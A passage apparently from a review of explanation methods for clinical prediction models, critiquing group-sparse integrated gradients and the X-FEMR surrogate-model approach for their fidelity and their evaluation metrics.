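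The other problem is that integrated gradients gives nearly every code some score, which makes the result hard to read. Their solution, group-sparse integrated gradients, keeps the straight path but changes how the steps are spaced along it, using $\alpha(t) = t^\theta$. With $\theta = 2$, for example, the first half of the steps covers only a quarter of the path. For each patient, the method uses the $\theta$ that minimizes the sum of the lengths of the codes' attribution vectors. This sum was 9 to 18 percent lower than with ordinary integrated gradients, and faithfulness hardly changed.

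Moving at a different speed along the same path does not change the exact integral. The shorter list of high scores must therefore come from approximating the integral with a limited number of steps, or from weighting the steps differently. This means the developer partly chooses how concentrated the scores are, as with the $\lambda$ setting in MMUGL.

### Explaining a copy of the model

In *X-FEMR*, Huang, Yin and colleagues (2026) explain a model by training a second one, called a surrogate, to imitate it. The original model, CLMBR-T-Base, has 141 million parameters and learned from 2.57 million patient records at Stanford. The surrogate is a three-layer transformer that receives the same records and learns to reproduce the original's yes-or-no predictions of a hospital stay of at least seven days or a transfer to intensive care. The researchers then use SHAP to find the events that most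 influence the surrogate's predictions.

The surrogate's explanation applies to the original model only if both predict the same things for the same patients, and often they didn't. For long stays, the surrogate found 60 percent of the positive cases, and only 41 percent of its positive predictions were correct. For transfers to intensive care, it found 25 percent of the positive cases, with an accuracy of 99.4 percent. These figures imply a test set of about 487 patients with only four positive cases, of which the surrogate found one. Even if the predictions matched perfectly, the explanation might not apply to the original, since Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial models gave nearly the same predictions as the originals with very different attention. Huang and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch between the two models as a limitation.

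They judge the explanations by the share of highlighted events that appear on a list of clinically established predictors, such as heart rate and blood pressure. The share was 31 percent for long stays and 27 percent for transfers, which they interpret as good agreement with clinical knowledge. But hospitals record vital signs many times a day, so these events would make up a large share of almost any selection from the record. Without the same figure for randomly chosen events, readers cannot tell whether 31 percent is high. Even with that comparison, the share would only measure plausibility, because nobody tested whether the original model relied on the highlighted events by removing them from its input and checking whether its predictions changed.
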